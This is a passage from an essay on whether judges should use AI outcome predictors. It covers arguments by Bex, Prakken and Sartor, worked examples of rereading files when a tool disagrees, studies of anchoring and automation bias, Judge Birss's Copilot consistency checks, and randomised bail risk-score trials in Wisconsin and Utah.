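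The urn example makes this look easier than it is, because its extra information is simple and has an obvious meaning, while a case file is complex and hard to interpret. In *ClassActionPrediction*, Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues (2022) asked legal experts to predict the outcomes of American class actions. The experts were right 53% of the time, while a model that read only the opening part of each complaint was right 63% of the time. The model's confidence also matched its results better than the experts' did. So the reference-class argument shows that a judge shouldn't simply adopt the frequency, but it doesn't show that his own estimate from the file will be closer to the truth. If he wants to know how his colleagues would decide, a good predictor may well be more accurate than his own guess.

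The last objection is that the tool only needs to make fewer errors than people. Bex and Prakken reply, as they do to the comparison with medicine, that forecasting a decision and making one are different tasks. Semo and colleagues could fairly compare people with a model because both were forecasting. Comparing a judge with a tool at deciding cases would require a standard of correct decisions other than what judges have decided.

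### Justice in the single case and fewer errors overall

In their paper on consistency, Bex and Prakken suppose for the sake of argument that research has shown that judges make fewer mistakes when they always follow a tool than when they study each case. They then ask whether judges should follow it, a question they credit to the legal theorist Giovanni Sartor. Their answer depends on what courts are for. If the aim is to make as few errors as possible in the long run, as a bank tries to lose as little as possible on its loans, they see no principled reason to refuse. If the aim is to do justice in the case at hand, they think predictions are irrelevant. They call the choice a matter of legal policy and believe that most legal procedure is built around the individual case.

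The bank example makes the two aims look further apart than they are. Unlike a bank, a court has no profit to protect, and its mistakes fall on the people who come before it. A thousand homeowners who did not yet know whose claim was strong would presumably prefer a court that got 50 of their cases wrong to one that got 100 wrong, and each mistake avoided means a just decision for one of them.

If judges always followed the tool, the homeowner would lose a hearing that could affect the result. If the tool takes no account of expert reports, her report cannot help her, however good it is. This objection concerns fair procedure more than accuracy, and it would hold even if the tool made fewer mistakes than the judge. Bex and Prakken partly rely on it when they say that a judge who always followed a prediction would very likely break current procedural rules, and that an opaque tool could not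 supply the reasons a court must give.

They also see a problem with the obvious compromise, in which the judge treats the prediction as one consideration among others. In the imagined research, judges made fewer errors when they always followed the tool. If they follow it only sometimes, the benefit may disappear, and nobody has explained how much weight to give a percentage relative to a witness statement.

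Consistency is a separate argument for predictors, and Bex and Prakken distinguish two versions of it. The first is that the same case should end the same way whichever judge hears it. Courts could guarantee this by making every judge follow the same tool, but the judges would then repeat any mistakes in its training cases. The second is that similar cases should end alike, but a judge can't learn from a bare prediction which cases are similar. A text-based model might treat two files as nearly identical because they differ by one word, even though that word shows whether the homeowner reported the leak in time.

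Bex and Prakken add that there is no reason to assume in advance that judges without such tools are less consistent. The asylum grant rates are evidence of serious inconsistency in some courts, but it is not yet known whether showing those judges a prediction would reduce it.

### Reasons instead of percentages

Bex and Prakken conclude that the only thing a predictor might offer a judge is the legal explanation that comes with its prediction. Suppose the tool in the roof case reports that similar claims failed because the owners told the builder about the leak after the contract's deadline. Once the judge has checked the contract and the date of the homeowner's letter, the 80% figure adds nothing. He should assess the argument as he would if the builder's lawyer had made it, and ignore that it came with a prediction.

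On this account, test results can help a court decide whether to give its judges access to a tool, but they cannot show that an argument is sound in a particular case. A tool may also explain its predictions badly even when they are accurate. Bex and Prakken therefore want legal experts to rate the explanations, and user trials to establish whether people make better decisions with the tool.

Such trials are rare, and the ones Prakken describes are old. Tessec, a Dutch system, helped civil servants decide social benefit claims. One study found errors in 34 of 50 cases before its introduction and in 18 of 50 afterwards. That is a large improvement, but the study was small and other things may also have changed. Benefit rules also give definite answers more often than a disputed building contract does. The program CATO taught law students to argue from precedents, and they improved about as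 much as students who had a human instructor. Both results suggest that software that works with legal reasons can help people, but neither concerned judges or predictions.

In *AI Approaches to Predictive Justice*, Galli and Sartor agree that an outcome prediction without an explanation is largely useless to a court. But they see no reason to welcome past decisions one at a time and reject them in statistical form, since judges already follow one another through printed precedents, sometimes without much thought. A judge can, however, explain why the reasons in a precedent don't apply to the case before him, which he can't do with a percentage that comes without reasons. Galli and Sartor's proposal would largely remove this difference, because they want systems to show the competing lines of case law together with the reasons for each.

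### Disagreement as a reason to reread

A judge could use an unexplained prediction more modestly, by ignoring the percentage and going back to the file whenever the tool disagrees with his draft. The tool would then not be recommending a result, and Kapoor and colleagues think such systems should never give a decision-maker a final recommendation.

Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases, each with two possible results, and is right in 90% of them, while the tool is right in 80%. Assume first that their errors are independent, so the tool is right 80% of the time whether or not the judge is. Its predictions will then match 720 of his 900 correct decisions and differ from 80 of his 100 mistakes.

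| Independent errors | Judge right | Judge wrong | Total | Chance that the judge is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool agrees | 720 | 20 | 740 | about 3% |
| Tool disagrees | 180 | 80 | 260 | about 31% |
| All cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |

Disagreement raises the chance that the judge is wrong from 10% to about 31%, and agreement lowers it to about 3%. He is still right in more than two-thirds of the disagreements. If he always deferred to the tool, his accuracy would fall from 90% to the tool's 80%. It makes more sense for him to reread the files where they disagree, because he would find a mistake in about one of every three, compared with one in ten if he picked files at random.

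Now assume that the tool shares 80% of the judge's errors. It is still right in 80% of all cases.

| Shared errors | Judge right | Judge wrong | Total | Chance that the judge is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool agrees | 780 | 80 | 860 | about 9% |
| Tool disagrees | 120 | 20 | 140 | about 14% |
| All cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |

The tool agrees with the judge in 80 of his 100 mistakes, so its agreement lowers the chance that he is wrong only from 10% to about 9%. When they disagree, he has to reopen seven files to find one mistake. If the tool shared 87.5% of his errors, disagreement would not change the chance that he was wrong, and if it shared more, disagreement would make him more likely to be right.

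Courts should expect something like this when they train a tool on their own past decisions, at least for mistakes their judges share. If the judges of one court habitually give too little weight to homeowners' experts, the tool will learn to do the same, and it will agree with the next judge who does it. But if the judge in the roof case overlooked a clause that his colleagues usually notice, a tool trained on their decisions has a fair chance of disagreeing with him. Courts cannot tell from the accuracy figure whether a tool shares their judges' mistakes, since the figure is 80% in both tables.

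Even the table with independent errors is weaker evidence of a tool's value than it seems, because a tool that ignores the facts of each case could produce it. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 claims deserve to fail, that the judge gets 10% of the good claims and 10% of the bad ones wrong, and that the tool prints "fails" every time. The tool is right in 80% of cases, and its errors are independent of his. It disagrees with all 260 of his drafts for homeowners, 80 of which are wrong, so it produces the same table. The judge learns from it only that good claims are rare. It would also prompt him to reread every decision for a homeowner, but none of the 20 cases that homeowners wrongly lost. A real predictor should do better, but the more it relies on how often claims fail in general, the more one-sided its prompts will be. A court could partly correct for that by having judges also reread a random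 sample of the cases in which the tool agrees with them.

Rereading can also do harm. Suppose the judge corrects half of the mistakes he rereads and keeps every correct draft. His accuracy rises from 90% to 94% if his errors and the tool's are independent, and to 91% if the tool shares most of his errors. But if disagreement shakes his confidence, he may also abandon correct drafts. Abandoning 22% of the correct drafts he rereads cancels the gain if the errors are independent, and abandoning about 8% cancels it if most are shared.

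Bex and Prakken's reference-class argument applies to the 31% as well, because that figure is a frequency across all of the judge's disagreements with the tool, and he knows more about this case than the fact that he and the tool disagree. If he knows that the tool ignores expert reports, and the homeowner's report settles the case, the chance that he is wrong is much lower than 31%. But when he chooses which files to reopen, he is dividing up his own time, not deciding anyone's claim, so he can reasonably aim for fewer errors over many cases, as a bank or a gambler would. The argument therefore rules out changing the result because of the disagreement itself, but not reopening the file because of it, provided that what he finds there decides the case. Bex and Prakken also fear that predictions will make judges intellectually lazy, and calculation can't show whether they will.

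### What "right" means

The tables assume that decisions can be checked as right or wrong. Galli and Sartor point out that a predictor of judgments has no objective "ground truth", because it predicts a human decision, and nothing outside the legal system can verify that the decision was correct. So for most courts, nobody knows whether the judges are right 90% of the time or how many of their errors a tool would share.

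Some mistakes are clear-cut. A judge who added up the damages wrongly or overlooked a deadline would admit it as soon as someone showed him. A tool trained on many judges' decisions is also least likely to share these errors, so they provide the strongest reason for a judge to reread a case when the tool disagrees with him.

For other decisions, "right" might mean what an appeal court would uphold, but many losing parties never appeal, so that test covers only some cases. It might also mean what most competent judges would decide. A predictor trained on the whole court estimates roughly that, but under this definition any judge in the minority is automatically wrong. The definition resembles the view of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, whom Stiglitz quotes as defining the law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". That view may suit a lawyer advising a client, but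 a judge on the highest court who adopted it would have to predict his own decisions to find out what the law is. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected to Holmes's view and held that people who accept legal rules use them as guides to conduct.

The majority can also be wrong. Stiglitz thinks a model trained on earlier decisions would probably have predicted that the challenge to school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education* would fail, but the Supreme Court ruled for the challengers in 1954. A judge who had ruled against segregation a few years earlier would have disagreed with the prediction, and few people today would call that ruling a mistake.

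In some areas of law, competent judges may disagree about the right answer. In Zambrano's French custody data, the Besançon appeal court placed children with their father in 27% of rulings and the Paris court in 16%, although both apply the same Civil Code. Differences between the families in the two regions may explain part of the gap. But models of individual judges also predicted their colleagues' rulings poorly, as one would expect if judges weigh the same facts differently and the code lets them. When a prediction differs from a judge's decision in a case like this, the judge may reread the whole file and find no mistake because he didn't make one.

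Predictors may also be less reliable in cases that divide judges. At the European Court of Human Rights, judges split somewhat more often over vulnerable applicants and over complaints against more democratic states. Xu and colleagues' model had an F1 score of 69% on unanimous votes and 54% on split ones. If a judge's colleagues would be divided over a case, he therefore has less reason than usual to think that disagreeing with the tool means he is wrong.

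## When the judge sees the prediction, and in what form

The judge in the roof case saw the 80% only after he had drafted a judgment for the homeowner. His court could instead show him the figure when he opens the file, or only if his draft looks unusual. It could keep the figure from him and use it to choose which judgments his colleagues should reread. Or it could do without a forecast and have a language model look for contradictions in his draft.

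| Arrangement | What the judge sees, and when | What a disagreement triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction first | The forecast, before he forms a view | Nothing, because he has recorded no view to compare with it |
| Prediction after a provisional decision | The forecast, once he has recorded a result and reasons | He rereads the file, then keeps or changes the decision |
| Consistency check | Passages in his finished draft that seem to conflict | He compares the passages and corrects any real conflict |
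| Range of past sentences | A chart or list of sentences in similar cases, usually before he passes sentence | He looks for facts that justify going outside the range |
| Alert for unusual decisions | Nothing, unless his draft departs sharply from the forecast | He checks the draft and may have to explain it |
| Selection for review | Nothing while he is deciding | Other judges look at the decision |

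Whatever its psychological effect, showing the prediction first means the judge never records what he would have decided without it. Neither he nor an appeal court can then tell whether the prediction changed the result.

### Committing to an answer first

No published experiment seems to have compared showing sitting judges a prediction before they make a provisional decision with showing it afterwards. The evidence on order comes from studies of doctors and lay people.

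In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists each read 40 X-rays and looked for 33 possible findings in every image. Eleven saw an AI system's results next to the X-ray, while the other eight had to enter provisional diagnoses before seeing the results. When the system flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw the flag immediately agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who diagnosed first. On the findings with the clearest answers, those who diagnosed first were more accurate when the system was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). Overall accuracy was similar for the two groups, at 90% and 91%, while the system alone reached 94%.

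The radiologists who answered before seeing the system's prediction revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses. Even when they disagreed with the system, they deferred to it only about 5% of the time. Answering first seems to have made them keep their diagnoses, whether right or wrong.

Lay people deferred to the prediction much more readily. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases, each with witness statements that all supported the same verdict. A fictitious AI system rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low, and in the last case its rating contradicted the witnesses. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the rating, 66% got it right, compared with 37% of those who saw the rating first.

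But the people who had judged first then saw the rating too, and had to confirm or modify their answer. Only 43% of their final answers were right, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34% at the same step. Only 10 of the 74 had adopted the machine's answer outright. Most of those who ended up wrong chose "medium", a compromise between what the witnesses said and the machine's rating. A judge could compromise in this way over damages or a prison term, but not when the only question in a case against a builder is whether the homeowner missed a deadline.

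A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had much the same result. When the rating was wrong, people who judged first gave better initial answers, but after seeing the rating they were no more accurate than the others. Recording an initial answer therefore keeps a record of what someone thought unaided, but it doesn't necessarily protect the final decision from a wrong rating. The screen design may have worsened the problem, because people had to confirm or modify the machine's assessment rather than their own. A court's software could instead display the judge's recorded decision with an option to change it.

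Agudo and colleagues also describe a more encouraging experiment by Green and Chen, who asked people to estimate the chance that defendants would miss court or be rearrested. People who made their own estimate, saw the algorithm's and then answered again were more accurate than those who saw the algorithm's estimate first or never saw it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the algorithm still did better than people who had its help.

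### How far experts move towards advice

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured how much weight experts give to a machine's estimate once they see it. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round they did half of the images under a ten-second countdown.

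The researchers treated each final estimate as a weighted average of the expert's earlier estimate and the machine's. The expert's estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the machine's 0.44, so someone who had said 20% and then saw 40% would typically end up a little below 30%. Under the countdown the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. More experienced participants relied on the machine somewhat less.

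Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, but they acknowledge that moving halfway towards a competent and independent second opinion can be rational. The experts' average error did fall, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The experts also moved towards the machine's poor estimates, though by less, and this is a better sign of bias.

To measure automation bias, the researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the level needed for a type of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert switched to the machine's side of that threshold. Of those changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The study counts those 38 as automation bias, a rate of 7% of assisted estimates. The countdown did not make such errors more common, but it made them larger. People's estimates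 vary from one occasion to the next, and nobody repeated the task without the machine, so some of the 38 errors might have happened anyway.

The machine's predictions therefore reduced the average error but moved more of the experts' estimates to the wrong side of the treatment threshold than to the right side. A court that evaluated a tool only by how close judges' estimates of risk or damages came to some benchmark could likewise miss a rise in wrong results among cases near a legal threshold. The study can't show whether it helps to commit to an estimate before seeing the prediction, because every expert did the unaided round first.

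### What carries over to judges

Radiologists agreed more with results they saw immediately, and this finding is the most likely to carry over to judges, because anchors sway judges too. The findings about accuracy carry over poorly. An X-ray system does the same job as the radiologist, so less agreement with an accurate system means worse readings. An outcome predictor doesn't do the judge's job, so a judge who agrees with it less may not be deciding any worse.

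Judges also work more slowly than the people in these experiments and have to write down their reasons. That could make a prediction less likely to sway them, but it could equally make them defend a draft that took three days to write. The radiologists stuck to diagnoses that had taken them minutes. Whether they saw the machine's prediction before or after making their own diagnosis had less effect on their agreement with it when a finding needed urgent care, perhaps because they put more effort into those diagnoses. Judges may also be careful in grave cases, but that is a guess from a small study of animal X-rays.

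Agudo and colleagues chose lay participants partly because earlier work had found that professionals behave similarly with such tools, but the pathologists' results suggest that experience makes some difference. The studies support asking judges to record a view before seeing the prediction, mainly so that this view can be compared with the outcome, but they don't show that judges will then use the prediction well.

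Appeal panels have another reason to delay showing the prediction. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) cites research in which a shared algorithm made people's answers more alike, so combining them lost some of what each person knew. If three judges see the same prediction before they confer, their agreement is a weaker check on their decision.

### Flags, explanations and conversations

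Small details of presentation can change how people respond to the same information. In the radiology study, a red triangle appeared when the AI system's confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the results immediately marked a finding as present 20% of the time when the confidence was just below that level and 48% when it was just above. For those who answered before seeing the results, the figures were 25% and 40%. The confidence itself barely changed, so most of the jump probably came from the triangle. A court that turns a probability into a red warning or a label such as "unusual" should expect it to influence judges more than the probability alone would.

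*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes four ways researchers have tried to make people think before they accept advice. Three of them delay the advice until the person asks for it, gives a provisional answer or waits 30 seconds. The fourth gives an explanation without a recommendation. The last fits courts best, because a judge can use a legal argument without knowing which result the tool recommends. It is close to evaluative AI, in which the system gives evidence for and against each possible answer and leaves the choice to the person.

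Explanations need to be ones that judges can use. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), researchers showed American judges the Public Safety Assessment with added "counterfactual" explanations, which state how the score would differ if some fact about the defendant were different. After the first four judges, the researchers added a presentation on what these explanations meant and how to use them, but it didn't change the judges' decisions. As the title suggests, a judge has to decide about the actual defendant, and knowing how a slightly younger defendant would score gives the judge no reason for or against release.

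A judge can also converse with a language model, but access alone may not help much. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

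In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave the same cases to 70 physicians, along with a version of GPT-4 instructed to set out where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor. Doctors scored 75% on their own, 82% when they consulted the model after answering and 85% when they consulted it first. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but doctors who consulted the model first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. These doctors had more experience with language models than those in Goh's study, so the structured comparison may not explain all of the improvement.

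In the same trial, the doctors who answered first pasted in their answers along with the case, and the instructions told the model to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of 29 such cases, the model's analysis still included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model was not given a doctor's answers. Telling a model to ignore a draft is therefore a poor substitute for withholding it. A judge who wants an independent view should keep his draft from the model and commit to his own answer before seeing the model's.

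### Checking a draft against itself

Sir Colin Birss, a senior English judge, gives his finished judgments to a model for a narrower purpose. As Chancellor of the High Court, he heads its Chancery Division, and he was previously the judiciary's lead judge on AI. He described the practice in a speech to the City of London Law Society on 22 April 2026, which the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published as *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (2026).

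After he finishes writing a judgment, Birss asks a secure version of Microsoft's Copilot, available to every judge in England and Wales, to check the judgment for internal inconsistencies. He called it "remarkably effective". He decides what to do with its proposals and doesn't always agree with them, but they have led him to clarify the wording of draft judgments. He said he had discovered this use only relatively recently, and listed it with three others: transcribing hearings, suggesting what to remove to anonymise a judgment, and finding things in old emails and files.

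In the same speech, he said that each judge decides whether to use AI, must be sure the system is secure, and takes full personal responsibility for everything issued in their name. He also pointed out that language models vary in their answers to the same question. A second run might therefore find a contradiction that the first one missed.

At a trademark lawyers' event in London, Birss said that the practice "makes me produce better judgments", but hinted that having AI write rulings from scratch would go too far, according to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says*. A part-time judge describes using language models even more cautiously in a comment that the legal journalist Joshua Rozenberg published with *Judging AI*. This judge asks them about the bias, tone, consistency and readability of judgments that are already public, so the feedback can affect only later cases.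 The same judge finds the secure Copilot "not very adept" at locating legal sources.

Unlike a forecast, a consistency check compares parts of the judgment with each other rather than with other judges' decisions. Suppose the judge in the roof case accepts in paragraph 12 that the homeowner reported the leak in March, but in paragraph 30 calculates her losses from a report in May. Copilot might list the two paragraphs, and the judge could see at once whether they conflict, without knowing how the model was trained or how often such claims fail. If they do conflict, that is a mistake whichever side should win.

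For the same reason, the check can't find what the draft leaves out. If the judge overlooked the clause limiting the builder's liability, he could write a consistent judgment that awards the homeowner too much. A prediction from the pleadings and evidence might draw his attention to the clause. A contradiction can also result from weak reasoning, and a judge might just change the wording when he ought to rethink the conclusion. If the date of the report decides whether the homeowner met a deadline, the judge needs to reconsider that question as well as make the two paragraphs agree.

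Birss's account is good evidence that an experienced judge finds the practice useful, but it doesn't include counts of the real inconsistencies Copilot found and missed, or of the false ones it flagged. A court could measure this quite easily by planting known contradictions in old judgments and counting how many Copilot catches.

### Showing the range of past sentences

Sentencing databases show what courts have done without predicting what the judge using them will do. The Judicial Commission of New South Wales runs a long-established one, the Judicial Information Research System. Judges can look up an offence to see which penalties courts have imposed and how long the prison terms were. They can narrow the figures by facts such as the offender's plea, age and criminal record, and read judgments to see why a court chose a particular sentence.

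The reasons for past sentences matter more than a chart of their lengths. In *Hili v The Queen* (2010), a federal sentencing case, Australia's High Court held that past sentences can establish what range courts have used but not that the range is correct. It added that a chart of sentence lengths does not show a judge why the courts fixed them. Essentially the same objection applies to a bare prediction, though a range at least shows how much courts have differed.

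Which past cases people read can also influence the sentence they choose. For *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) recruited 94 postgraduate criminal law students in China, most of whom had passed the national judicial exam. Each chose a sentence in four real cases after reading six similar ones. The researchers took the similar cases from the same 30 search results but varied the selection, so that some participants saw mostly lighter sentences, some saw mostly harsher ones and some saw a balanced set.

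| Average sentence, in months | Lighter set | Balanced set | Harsher set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 6.7 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| Robbery | 32.9 | 37.1 | 49.6 |
| Rape | 30.5 | 34.0 | 38.7 |
| Murder | 136.5 | 135.1 | 161.5 |

For robbery, rape and murder, participants who saw the harsher set imposed significantly longer sentences than those who saw the balanced one, about a third longer for robbery. The lighter set had no significant effect compared with the balanced one in any of the four cases. The injury case showed no clear pattern, though ten participants who chose an unusually lenient penalty for it said afterwards that the similar cases had influenced them.

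This is the closest available test with law-trained people, though the participants had little practical experience. Wang and colleagues varied what participants saw but not when they saw it, and had no group that passed sentence without seeing similar cases. Past sentences should have some influence, since consistency requires it, but here an arbitrary choice among equally relevant cases changed the result. A court that shows its judges six search results should therefore also show them the whole range those results came from, and let the parties see how the system chose the six.

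### Alerts and selection for review

Some Chinese systems alert the judge only when the draft decision is far from the prediction. The judge then doesn't see a prediction in ordinary cases, but the court has to decide how large a difference should trigger an alert. In the earlier example with independent errors, an alert for every disagreement would interrupt the judge in 260 of 1,000 cases, and in most of those the draft would be correct.

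*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models how judges might react to a tool over time. Judges in the models become more inclined to follow the tool the more often they see its advice, and less inclined when it warns them too often or they see it make mistakes. These are assumptions drawn from research in psychology and other fields, not measurements of judges. They suggest that a court can't fix the right number of alerts in advance and that testing a tool in a few cases may be a poor guide to general use. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) trains a system to give advice only where it is likely to improve the person's decision. Doing this in a court would again require an independent way to tell which decisions had improved.

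A judge who receives no alert may also take that as approval, even though a tool trained on his colleagues' decisions will not flag the mistakes they share.

Keeping the prediction away from the deciding judge avoids some of these problems. *Statistical Precedent* (Copus, 2020) proposes this for the US federal courts of appeals, whose caseload grew by 1,436% between 1960 and 2010. Three-judge panels usually decide these appeals, but a larger group of the court's judges can rehear a case. Larger groups reheard 1.5% of cases in 1964 and only 0.19% by the time Copus wrote.

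He uses "statistical precedent" to mean a model's estimate of how often the court has reversed decisions in cases like this one. The model is trained on details such as the subject, the lower-court judge and the text of the briefs. If a panel's decision differs greatly from the forecast, the court would send it to judges outside the panel, who could comment or consider a rehearing. If the panel had also left the decision unpublished, as happens in almost 90% of appeals, the decision would go on a public "high-risk" list. Forecasts near 50% would point to areas where the law is unsettled and the court should publish more guidance.

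Laqueur and Copus (2020), in *Machines Finding Injustice*, argue that flagging decisions this way largely avoids the usual objections to algorithms in law, because a prediction only directs attention and people still correct the mistake. This is a strong argument for flagging, and it is consistent with the view that a disagreement can justify reopening a file but not changing the result. But they also describe the prediction as effectively an estimate of the percentage of judges who would disagree. The European Court of Human Rights data showed that a well-calibrated forecast can still be far from that percentage, so a flagged decision may be one that every judge would have made after reading the file.

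The reviewers could be anchored too, since they can infer from the label "outlier" that a decision differed from the model's prediction. A court could mix flagged decisions with randomly chosen ones and not tell the reviewers which are which. It could then also compare the two groups to see whether flagged decisions contain more mistakes.

Copus would also use very high or very low forecasts to identify easy cases that are likely to come out right with limited attention. This is riskier than flagging cases for an extra reading, because it may lead to some cases being read less. He has a point that courts already ration attention, often by crude signs such as whether someone has a lawyer. But if the homeowner's appeal belonged to a class that nearly always fails, she would get less attention when she needed someone to notice that her claim was different.

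### A worked protocol

On this evidence, the safest arrangement for a single judge is to record a decision before seeing the prediction, and then to see the legal points before the number. If court rules allow the check, it might work as follows in the roof case.

1. **Record.** The judge writes that the homeowner wins, gives his reasons and notes the point he is least sure of. The contract required her to report a leak within 28 days of noticing it. He accepts her evidence that she noticed it on 1 June and wrote to the builder on 20 June. The software dates and locks this record, and the prediction tool never receives it.

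2. **Reveal.** The tool works from the pleadings and evidence. The judge first sees the legal points that it links to similar results, then the cases behind them, and only then the 80%. His own decision stays on the screen as the one he may keep or change. There is no red flag and no countdown.

3. **Reconsider.** One of the points is late notice. The judge goes back to the file and finds an invoice for a dehumidifier, hired on 10 May. If she hired it because of the leak, she reported the leak after 41 days. Neither side has raised this, so he invites both to comment before he relies on it. The homeowner produces a plumber's bill showing that she needed the dehumidifier for a burst pipe in the kitchen. He keeps his decision and adds a paragraph about the notice. If she had no answer, he could rule for the builder because the notice was late, and the judgment would explain why.

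4. **Log.** The record shows what output he saw and when, which documents he reread, whether the result or the reasons changed, and the legal ground for any change. He makes an entry even if nothing changed.

Judges should also reread a random sample of the cases in which the tool agrees with them. Someone else should review the logs from time to time. If judges often move their decisions towards the prediction without citing a new point from the file, they are probably following the number. If they never change their drafts, either the drafts were sound or the check has become a formality, and a second reader could review a sample to find out which.

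An outside reader matters because people find it reassuring just to have a human make the decision. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants rated decisions by a machine as less fair than decisions by a person. The gap disappeared when a person reviewed the machine's recommendation, even minimally. Public confidence is therefore a poor test of whether the judge did step 3. A more direct test is to check the log for results that changed without a recorded legal ground. The reader can then send those judgments back to the judge before he signs them.

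## What judges do when they are given predictions

Most evidence from working courts concerns risk scores in American criminal cases. In the two randomised trials, judges saw the score before they decided, so neither tested a check made after the decision, like the one in the roof case.

Some of this evidence should still apply to outcome predictors, because it shows whether experienced judges adopt a machine's recommendation wholesale, ignore it or shift a little towards it. Findings on whether a score improved decisions are less applicable, because no later event will show whether the homeowner should have won. Judges may also find it harder to depart from an outcome predictor than from a risk score, because they would be disagreeing with how their colleagues would probably have decided, not just with a formula about someone's future.

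### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The first randomised field trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Shortly after an arrest there, a judicial officer decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, a written promise to return to court, or to require cash bail.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which a court clerk numbered cases in sequence, and prosecutors could not influence the numbers. Staff gave the judge a printout of the assessment for even-numbered cases but not for odd-numbered ones.

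The printout showed separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new offence, a flag for the risk of a new violent offence, and the age and criminal history used to calculate the scores. A second formula, the Decision Making Framework (DMF), combined the scores with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. The judge could ignore the recommendation. With or without the printout, he had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes told him about the person's job, family and ties to the area.

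Staff calculated the assessment for every case, including those in which the judge never saw it, so researchers could count how often his decisions matched recommendations he had not seen. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 1,891 first arrests, using interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases. The judge's decisions matched 70% of the recommendations he had not seen and 75.5% of those he had.

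Agreement is therefore a poor measure of influence. Someone who knew only the second figure might think that the judge was largely following the tool, but he would have made most of the same decisions without it. The best estimate of its influence is the difference between the two figures, 5.6 percentage points. Without the printout, the judge departed from about 30% of recommendations, and seeing them removed a little under a fifth of those departures. (In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate at which judges followed recommendations they had seen. In the trial's own table, that is the rate for recommendations the judge had not seen.)

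The total number of cash bail decisions is just as misleading, because the printout had two opposite effects. When the tool recommended cash bail, seeing the recommendation raised the judge's use of cash bail from 43% to 52%. When the tool recommended a signature bond, seeing that recommendation lowered his use of cash bail from 15% to 11%. The two shifts almost cancelled out, so he imposed cash bail in about 25% of cases with or without the printout.

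Influence is even harder to measure in a single case. The Associated Press (2019) described a hearing in Dane County for a man who had three pending misdemeanour cases and had missed a court date. The commissioner running the hearing said it was "a close call". He ordered a signature bond and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". He may have relied on the assessment to decide, or he may have cited it to support a decision he had already made.

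### A second trial in Utah

The same researchers ran a similar trial in four Utah counties, where judges made the first decision from paper files, without a hearing or any argument from lawyers. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases.

| Share of all cases | Wisconsin, not shown | Wisconsin, shown | Utah, not shown | Utah, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge matches the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
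| Judge is harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Judge is more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

When they disagreed with the tool, the Wisconsin judge was usually more lenient and the Utah judges were usually much harsher. In both places, showing judges the recommendation raised agreement by about six percentage points. Utah judges who had the tool still departed from more than half of its recommendations, but they let 24% of people go without cash bail, compared with 18% when judges did not have the tool. How often judges agree with a tool therefore doesn't show how much it influences them.

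### Why better decisions did not follow

It is harder to tell whether the Wisconsin judge made fewer mistakes with the printout, because when he imposed cash bail, nobody could find out how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond.

Random assignment offers a way around this problem. It makes the two groups similar, so about the same share of each would have committed no new offence on a signature bond, even though nobody knows what that share is. In the early data, 52.4% of people in the group without the printout received a signature bond and committed no new offence, compared with 53.1% in the group with it. The share given unnecessary cash bail must therefore have been 0.7 points lower with the printout. The share given a signature bond who went on to commit an offence was also lower, at 21.3% compared with 22.4%.

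Chance could easily produce differences this small. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new offences or new violent offences. They call their estimates relatively precise, but a rough calculation from the same counts suggests the true change in the error rate for new offences could be several percentage points in either direction. The interim data therefore rule out a dramatic improvement but not a modest gain or loss.

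The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), found much the same. The printout moved decisions modestly but significantly towards its recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for new offences, the share who received signature bonds fell from 58% to 45%, and most of the difference went to cash bail of $500 or less. But the printout didn't significantly change missed court dates, days in jail, measures of racial fairness or the share of people who committed a new offence, which was 28% in the group with the printout and 27% in the other group.

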